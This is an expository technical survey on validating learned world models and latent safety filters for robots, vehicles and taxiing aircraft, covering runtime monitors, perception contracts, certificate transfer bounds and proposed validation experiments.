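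The most detailed evidence that accurate prediction isn't enough comes from a study of the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published world model of the robot and trained walking controllers inside it and its variants. The available recording contains 200 seconds of trotting and no falls. Singh then ran the controllers in a hand-built physics model. Every world model that Singh trained from scratch produced controllers that fell or stood still. Another 18 world models were copies of the published one, briefly retrained on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced controllers that failed. The test covered one robot and used no hardware, so the failure rates on a real ANYmal could differ.

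Optimisation makes gaps between a model and the real system worse, because a controller trained inside the model can exploit the model's errors. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) describes a policy that usually achieved a perfect score in a learned environment but did worse than random actions in the actual one. The policy would have passed verification that covered only the learned environment.

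Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose validating a driving world model in stages. The model must produce coherent video, respond to the car's actions, match real behaviour within a declared range of conditions, and allow engineers to tell its own failures from the car's. A measured correlation with real outcomes counts as safety evidence only after the model meets these requirements. The order matters because one of the two models they tested produced better video than the other but followed the car's actions less well. They also explain that a test car may take a model beyond its data, because human drivers chose the actions in most recordings and the model has little basis for predicting the results of actions they rarely take.

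Researchers have found system failures missing from models wherever they have looked for them, including in ordinary simulators. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a robot task in which the target system failed and its simulated counterpart did not. This evidence does not rule out a world model that contains every relevant failure.

### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

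If engineers cannot establish beforehand that the model fits, the system can check during operation. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a vehicle validated under certain assumptions has to keep determining whether they hold and, when they don't, what that means for safe operation.

ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed, derives such checks from the model itself. It starts from a verified model and uses a proof to produce a formula that compares two successive measurements. The formula is true exactly when the model allows the change between them. For the stop-sign car under full braking, the model predicts that after t seconds

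v⁺ = v − bt and d⁺ = d − vt + ½bt²,

where v⁺ and d⁺ are the new speed and distance. At 10 m/s with b = 5 m/s², the car should slow to 9.5 m/s in a tenth of a second. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the speedometer shows 9.6 m/s. The check fails, and the car knows that its proof no longer applies.

Detecting weak brakes may not prevent a car from overshooting a stop sign, because a car that accelerated at the last permitted moment will overshoot even under full braking. A monitor protects the car only if the designer has left some margin for the time after the alarm, or if the monitor detects the weak brakes at an earlier stop.

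Other monitors learn the boundary of the operational design domain from simulations. Scenic is a language for describing a range of scenes, and VerifAI is a toolkit that samples those scenes, runs the system in a simulator and records violations of the specification. A small classifier that uses only information available on board can then be trained on these records. For Boeing's taxiing network, the classifier could learn to hand over to the pilot in the early afternoon under a clear sky, even if the records didn't identify the aircraft's shadow as the cause of the violations. But it would not learn to hand over for dirt on the lens if no simulated scene included dirt.

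### Correcting perception with an inverse contract

An alarm usually stops the vehicle or calls a human. Miao and colleagues instead tried to keep the vehicle driving safely despite bad estimates from the perception network. They used the preimage of a perception contract, M⁻¹(y), which is the set of all true states in which the network could have returned the estimate y.

The controller then acts as if the riskiest state in this set were the true one. If a car's contract allows errors of 10% and the network returns 12 m, the true distance lies between 10.9 and 13.3 m, so the car behaves as if it were 10.9 m from the sign. At 10 m/s it must not accelerate, although the raw estimate would have allowed it. The method needs a measure of risk under which any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. If this holds and the true state is always in the set, the system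 never leaves its invariant set.

A test of the idea in the CARLA driving simulator used a cruise-control system that keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead. Two published networks supplied the estimates. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe when the system used the true values from the simulator, but only the nine in clear weather were safe when it used the networks' estimates.

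A Bayesian neural network learned the preimage from 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. Its weights are random, so repeated queries give a spread of answers. With its corrections, the car drove safely in 33 of the 45 scenarios that had been unsafe, and in all nine of the others. The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the safety improvement did not come merely from driving very slowly.

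Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 remaining failures and found that in each one the true state was outside the computed set at some point. They attribute the failures to these misses, which is consistent with the theorem. On test data from outside the training set, the computed set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

The results by controller suggest that this is only part of the explanation. All three controllers ran with the same networks, roads and weather, and each had 15 unsafe scenarios. The correction made all 15 safe with one controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third. The steering law seems to determine how much harm a miss does or how often the car enters states where misses occur. Choosing a more suitable controller might improve safety as much as learning a better preimage.

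### Why a monitor faces the same problem

All these monitors depend on sensor readings. This causes little trouble for monitoring speed, because a wheel sensor works the same way in fog and sunshine. But a monitor for perception may rely on the output of the network it is checking, so it can miss the network's errors.

Suppose the network always overestimates distance by 1.5 m. The car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 11 m from the sign, but the network estimates 12.5 m. After a tenth of a second of braking, the car is 10.025 m away and the estimate is 11.525 m. The true and estimated distances have both shrunk by 0.975 m, as the equations predict, so a ModelPlex check on these estimates passes. The check would catch an estimate that jumps from one image to the next, but a constant error produces the same readings as a correctly measured car 1.5 m farther from the sign.

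A learned preimage has a similar weakness, since it describes the errors that occurred in the weather it was trained on. In denser fog, a true state may produce an estimate that it never produced during training. The network that computes the preimage takes only the estimate as input, so its output does not change with the fog.

Monitors that measure unfamiliarity depend on their own calibration. In Singh's audit, an ensemble of predictions ranked errors well, but the true outcome lay within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6% of the time, instead of the expected 68%. Two other checks that had looked useful for comparing simulators did not work as alarms during operation. Oefinger and colleagues suggest detecting unfamiliar inputs with conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on the rate of false alarms for familiar inputs but no minimum detection rate for unfamiliar ones.

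The best practical way to catch camera errors is to add a different kind of sensor. Radar measures distance by the travel time of radio waves, so glare that misleads a camera does not affect it, and a steady error of 1.5 m in the camera's estimate shows up as a disagreement between the two. The remaining danger is a cause that misleads both sensors at once. Engineers still have to measure how often that happens, but because the sensors work on different physical principles, there is some reason to expect it to be much rarer than an error in the camera alone.

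### Can anyone prove safety in an open world?

Some people go further and argue that nobody can prove such a system safe in an open world, because it cannot reliably quantify what it doesn't know. A system can notice an unfamiliar condition only if its features distinguish that condition from familiar ones. It learns those features from familiar conditions, so nobody can guarantee that they will distinguish conditions no one has seen yet. For example, the network may mistake a person on a new kind of electric scooter for a pedestrian, even though the rider moves three times as fast.

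This is correct for a proof without assumptions about the world. One reply, which Dalrymple and colleagues also make, is to state the assumptions openly. Engineers can then count a later version of the guarantee as progress if it needs fewer assumptions.

The stronger reply is that statistics can estimate how likely unknown conditions are without listing them. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 recorded drives by circumstance and find 40 circumstances that occurred exactly once. A rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next drive involves a new circumstance at about 40 / 10,000, or 0.4%. Similarly, the 3/n rule uses a record without failures to put an upper limit on the total failure rate from all causes, including those that nobody has imagined.

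Both calculations assume that the next drive comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. That assumption becomes less accurate as new scooters go on sale and cities redesign their junctions, so engineers have to keep collecting data after the car is on the road. The open-world argument therefore rules out a permanent guarantee but allows a temporary one. The 3/n rule determines how much data a temporary guarantee needs, and guarantees about road deaths need a great deal.

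### An experiment that would settle the question

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from simulators. No study described here has fixed a complete proof in advance and then measured how often its condition fails at a new real-world location. Taxiing aircraft would suit such a test because they move slowly, a safety pilot can take over, and satellite positioning with a ground station can record the true offset to within centimetres without using the camera.

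The team would fix the network, the controller, the model and the proof before the test. It would use existing data to predict how often runs at new airports will fall outside the model, and publish that prediction. A second team would use the same data and ordinary testing methods, without a proof, to predict the rate of unsafe runs. Someone independent would then choose the airports and times of day.

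If runs left the model about as often as predicted, engineers could establish the condition in one place and rely on it in another. If runs left it much more often, the proof would have protected against new conditions no better than the data behind it, and the comparison with the second team would show whether the proof had helped at all. The logs would also show whether monitors raise the alarm early enough for the pilot to act. If an aircraft left the runway while staying inside the model, there would be a mistake in the proof or in the software that implements it.

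The sample size has to be the number of airports, not the number of runs, because all runs at one airport share its markings, surface and surroundings. Three hundred clean runs at a single airport would provide almost no evidence about how the system performs at another. Ten clean runs at each of 30 airports would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one airport in ten causes problems that often appear within ten runs. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred would take ten clean runs at each of about 300 airports.

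## Whether a learned state keeps the facts that safety depends on

Suppose a colour camera points down at a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax must stay below 72 °C, but it looks the same at 65 °C and at 75 °C. An encoder that receives only the picture produces the same latent state at both temperatures, so any rule that depends only on the latent state must respond the same way to both. If the rule leaves the pan on the hotplate, it allows the wax to overheat at 75 °C, and if it lifts the pan, it interrupts heating unnecessarily at 65 °C.

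The argument applies to any encoder and any rule, including one that chooses at random. If 100 pans look the same and 10 are too hot, a rule that lifts a random half of the pans will, on average, leave five hot ones on the plate and lift 45 safe ones.

The learned state may lack the pan's temperature because the camera doesn't record it, or because the encoder discards evidence of it that the picture does show. A better encoder can fix only the second problem. Memory sometimes fixes the first, since a robot that saw the pan go onto the hotplate ten minutes ago can guess that it is hot. But if two pans have the same history of pictures, the robot will treat them the same way, even if one hotplate is set higher.

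### What training for prediction can discard

Training may not reward an encoder for keeping safety-relevant facts, so the encoder can discard them. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that an encoder trained to predict its own next latent state can reach the training optimum while discarding every unstable quantity. A quantity is unstable if it grows unless the controller corrects it.

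For example, let r double at each step and s halve, and let the action a be added to both:

r′ = 2r + a and s′ = s/2 + a.

An encoder that keeps only s can predict the next s perfectly. It also satisfies the usual safeguard against trivial encoders, which requires the latent states to be spread out. But it discards r, which grows from 1 mm to over a metre in ten steps if uncorrected. For linear systems, Toso and colleagues prove that a controller can stabilise the system from the latent state only if every unstable quantity affects that state, immediately or later.

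Their remedy is to train a second network to reconstruct the actions from the first and last latent states of a short run. After two steps, the actions (2, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect on s, but the first pair adds 4 to r and the second adds 1, so the network can distinguish them only if the encoder keeps r. If the reconstruction is exact, the latent state keeps everything the actions can influence within the run, without anyone having to name it. But this doesn't guarantee that it keeps things the robot can't influence, such as the position of a wall.

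### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, ran the pan-of-wax experiment on a real robot arm. They use "estimation gap" for cases where the observations don't reveal whether the system is violating a constraint now. In a "prediction gap", a failure is visible once it happens, but the observations don't allow a reliable forecast. They contrast both with ordinary state estimation, where an engineer has listed temperature as a variable and a filter can track its uncertainty, whereas a learned latent state may not represent temperature at all.

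In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan on a hotplate, and a latent safety filter had to lift the pan in time. The filter overrides actions that it predicts will lead to failure. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials with a colour and an infrared camera, but failed in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone. The colour-only filter could trigger its backup policy, but that policy usually left the pan on the hotplate.

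A simulation of a vehicle in a hot zone suggests how such a policy can arise. The colour images showed overheating only after the vehicle had left the zone. The colour-only filter learned to stop inside the zone, where its images never showed a failure, while the filter with infrared images learned to drive out.

To close the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues trained a model that receives only colour images but has to reconstruct the infrared images as well. The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but so would a rule that immediately lifts every pan. On their infrared scale, the new filter acted at about 67 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 4 °C, compared with 71 °C and 1.5 °C for the filter with both cameras. The extra training seems to have taught the model that lifting prevents overheating, but it could not show the model how hot the pan was. They estimate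 that the encoded colour image removed only 15% of the uncertainty about whether the pan was too hot, compared with 22% before the change and 80% for an infrared image.

To test the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. In 50 runs with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once. The team then used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold so that the filter would allow about 12% of spills.

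| Share of 50 runs in which the filter allowed pouring | Colour only | Colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle (pouring spills rice) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle (pouring is safe) | 18% | 60% |

The colour-only filter treats full and empty bottles almost alike, as expected from the encoder argument. Calibration controlled the number of spills, but it also forbade 82% of the harmless movements.

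### When a certificate carries over to the real system

A proof can still be useful when the encoder is lossy, meaning that it maps several physical states to the same latent state. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) derive conditions under which a certificate proved in the latent space also holds for the physical system.

Let h(x) measure the true safety of a physical state, with negative values for unsafe states, and let φ(z) be a barrier function of the latent state. The theorem assumes that

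- in the learned model, φ never falls faster than αφ per second;
- φ changes by at most L per unit of change in the latent state;
- the model's error in the latent state's rate of change is at most γ;
- among reachable states that share a latent state, h is never more than D below its value at a chosen reference state;
- φ is never greater than h at the reference state.

If the system starts with φ ≥ −Lγ/α, then at all times

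h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

The first term accounts for the effect of prediction errors, which earlier work had bounded. The second, which Mootz and colleagues call the fiber defect, accounts for the information the encoder discards. Since the bound is negative, the designer has to raise the filter's threshold by both margins and check the barrier condition again.

For the pan, h is 72 °C minus the temperature. Suppose pans with the same latent state differ by up to 15 °C and φ assumes the coolest, so D is 15 °C. If L = 1, γ = 0.2 °C per second and α = 0.1 per second, the other margin is 2 °C. The filter must therefore keep the assumed temperature below 55 °C, and it will often lift a pan that could have stayed on the plate.

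No margin is large enough if the discarded quantity has no effect on the latent state, grows without limit, and keeps making the system less safe as it grows. Mootz and colleagues demonstrate this with a pole balanced on a frictionless cart that must stay on a 4 m track. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change, which are enough to predict the pole's motion exactly because that motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed. In two runs with identical latent states and commands, the cart ran off opposite ends of the track, after 1.8 and 9.0 seconds.

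A monitor that reads only the latent states and commands can't distinguish these runs. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes using the prediction errors the robot observes to correct a filter's safety values during operation. This can help when the model predicts the latent state badly, but here the prediction error is zero.

Hidden quantities do less harm if they die out on their own, because D then stays finite. For linear systems, the theorem implies that a certificate can carry over if and only if safety doesn't depend on any hidden quantity that grows. This result requires that h is linear, that the visible part of the state stays bounded, and that some technical conditions hold. An engineer who knows the system's equations can check whether safety depends on a growing hidden quantity before training a controller.

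The team also trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, half of them with an added requirement that the cart's position be readable from the latent state. The requirement reduced the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where h is at most 1. The estimated bound could show safety in some region for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the requirement, but for none of the 29 usable encoders trained without it. Average prediction error was slightly higher with the requirement, so choosing encoders by prediction error would have favoured the group trained without it.

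In practice, 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so an encoder without a useful certificate may still work well with a particular controller. The encoders received the true physical state instead of images, and the margins were estimated from samples, so the results are useful for comparing encoders but do not certify any of them.

### How much safe behaviour latent filters forbid

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state, which is rarely available for camera-based systems. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, replace it with a measure, the overlap, that needs only recorded actions and their outcomes. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

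A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded unsafe action must refuse every action in a cell that contains a recorded unsafe one. It therefore refuses at least the share of safe actions that lie in such cells. If 300 of 1,000 safe actions do, the filter refuses at least 30% of the safe actions.

The team compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block that changed position between episodes. Only the camera showed the block. The first design trained a safety classifier on top of an unchanged world model. The second also used the safety labels to train the world model, and the third trained a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. Conformal calibration set each design's safety filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

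| | Classifier on the world model | Labels added to world-model training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block hazards only | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with about 7% with the separate encoder.

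The third row shows a danger in the 2% guarantee. All three filters met it on average, but the first accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. To find out why, the team made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The first filter judged both scenes correctly in none of the pairs, the second in 10% and the third in 86%.

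The first design's world model discarded information about the block, even though it was trained with the action-reconstruction method of Toso and colleagues. This is consistent with the limits of their theorem, since the ball's actions can't move the block.

The overlap depends on cell size. With twice as many latent cells, it falls to 84–86% for the first design and 37% for the third, and it would be zero if every recorded action had its own cell. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but not as an absolute measure of how much a trained filter must reject. Mootz and colleagues also tested only one environment and one world model.

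### Giving latent variables a physical meaning

One way to keep the necessary facts is to decide in advance what the latent variables mean. In *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) call a world model physically interpretable if a function translates its latent state into the physical state, and if predicting and then translating gives the same result as translating and then applying the true physics. Engineers can then write a requirement like |p| ≤ 10 about the latent state and compare the model's predictions with measurements.

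To get closer to this ideal, they divide the latent state into parts that represent different things, such as the vehicle's own motion, its relation to other vehicles, and everything else. They then train each part to respond correctly to changes in the image. For example, brightening the image should leave the position unchanged, while shifting the image should shift the position. Training also uses whatever labels exist, from exact positions to rough ranges. Their fourth principle is to generate separate parts of the image with separate networks. In two simulated tasks, the first three principles generally improved predictions of the physical state.

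There is good evidence that success at a task doesn't by itself produce a learned state that keeps the facts safety depends on. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three well-known world models on simple control tasks. Some controllers earned high rewards even though their models predicted the latent state poorly a few steps ahead. Velocities were harder to recover from the latent state than positions, especially when the models learned from images. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) argues that models trained to predict observations may certify behaviour that is unsafe in reality, and recommends explicit physical structure instead.

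The opposing argument is that fixing the variables in advance brings back the hand-written model and its omissions. The definition used by Peper and colleagues assumes a minimal set of variables that fully describes the environment. Nobody has that set for a folded shirt, and an engineer might list position and speed for the pan but forget temperature. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) likewise notes that models built on physical variables such as mass and friction contain strong human assumptions about how the world changes.

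Peper and colleagues accept part of this. They write that people struggle to put their implicit knowledge of the physical world into words, and they hope to extract some of it from large language models. They do not measure the gap between the world model and the real world. In their baseline model, only the first few of 64 latent dimensions had a prescribed meaning, so the rest could represent anything or nothing useful.

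*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) takes a middle position, proposing to constrain the latent variables that matter for action and leave appearance to more flexible components. This is sensible where engineers know which variables matter, but those variables are hard to separate from appearance. For example, engineers would probably have classed the shadow that misled Boeing's taxiing system as appearance.

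There is a strong case for naming the variables that engineers already know to be important, as the cart's position shows, but this gives little protection against omitting others. Training on outcomes, as with the separate safety encoder, avoids this problem because it needs no list of variables. However, it can learn only from failures in the data whose causes the sensors can detect.

### Finding a missing quantity before deployment

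The disagreement would largely disappear if engineers had a test that could detect before deployment that the latent state is missing a safety-relevant quantity, even if they didn't know which one. No test that uses only latent states and commands can do this, including prediction error. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider check whether a second network can recover each physical variable from the latent state, but this requires the true state and a list of variables to look for. Kim and colleagues' information measure needs only safety labels, but a low score may reflect a poor classifier rather than a missing quantity.

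A more promising test would compare outcomes. Engineers would record many situations, find pairs with nearly the same latent state and the same subsequent actions, and use an independent instrument to check whether both ended safely. If one pan burns and its match doesn't, the latent state may be missing a relevant fact, such as temperature, even if nobody thought to check for it. Repeating runs under physically identical conditions would show how often outcomes differ by chance. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent pairs with no difference in safety would put the rate of such differences below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

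The test can't detect that a quantity is missing from the latent state if that quantity never varies in the recordings, because it then can't cause a disagreement. If every bottle in the laboratory is full, for example, no pair will show that the camera can't see the rice. Pairs must also match closely, or ordinary differences between them will look like missing information. Close matches are rare when the latent state has hundreds of dimensions.

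A blind trial could measure how serious these problems are. One team would build a set of robot tasks, some with a hidden cause of failure, such as a hot plate, a heavy load or a slippery floor, and some without one. A second team, not told which tasks have a hidden cause, would choose what to record, train the encoders and predict which encoders lack a safety-relevant quantity. The first team would then vary the hidden causes and count the failures. If the second team found nearly all the defective encoders with few false alarms, engineers could rely on learned states without naming every variable first. If it found only the causes already on its list, a learned state would miss the same causes as a hand-written one and be harder to inspect.
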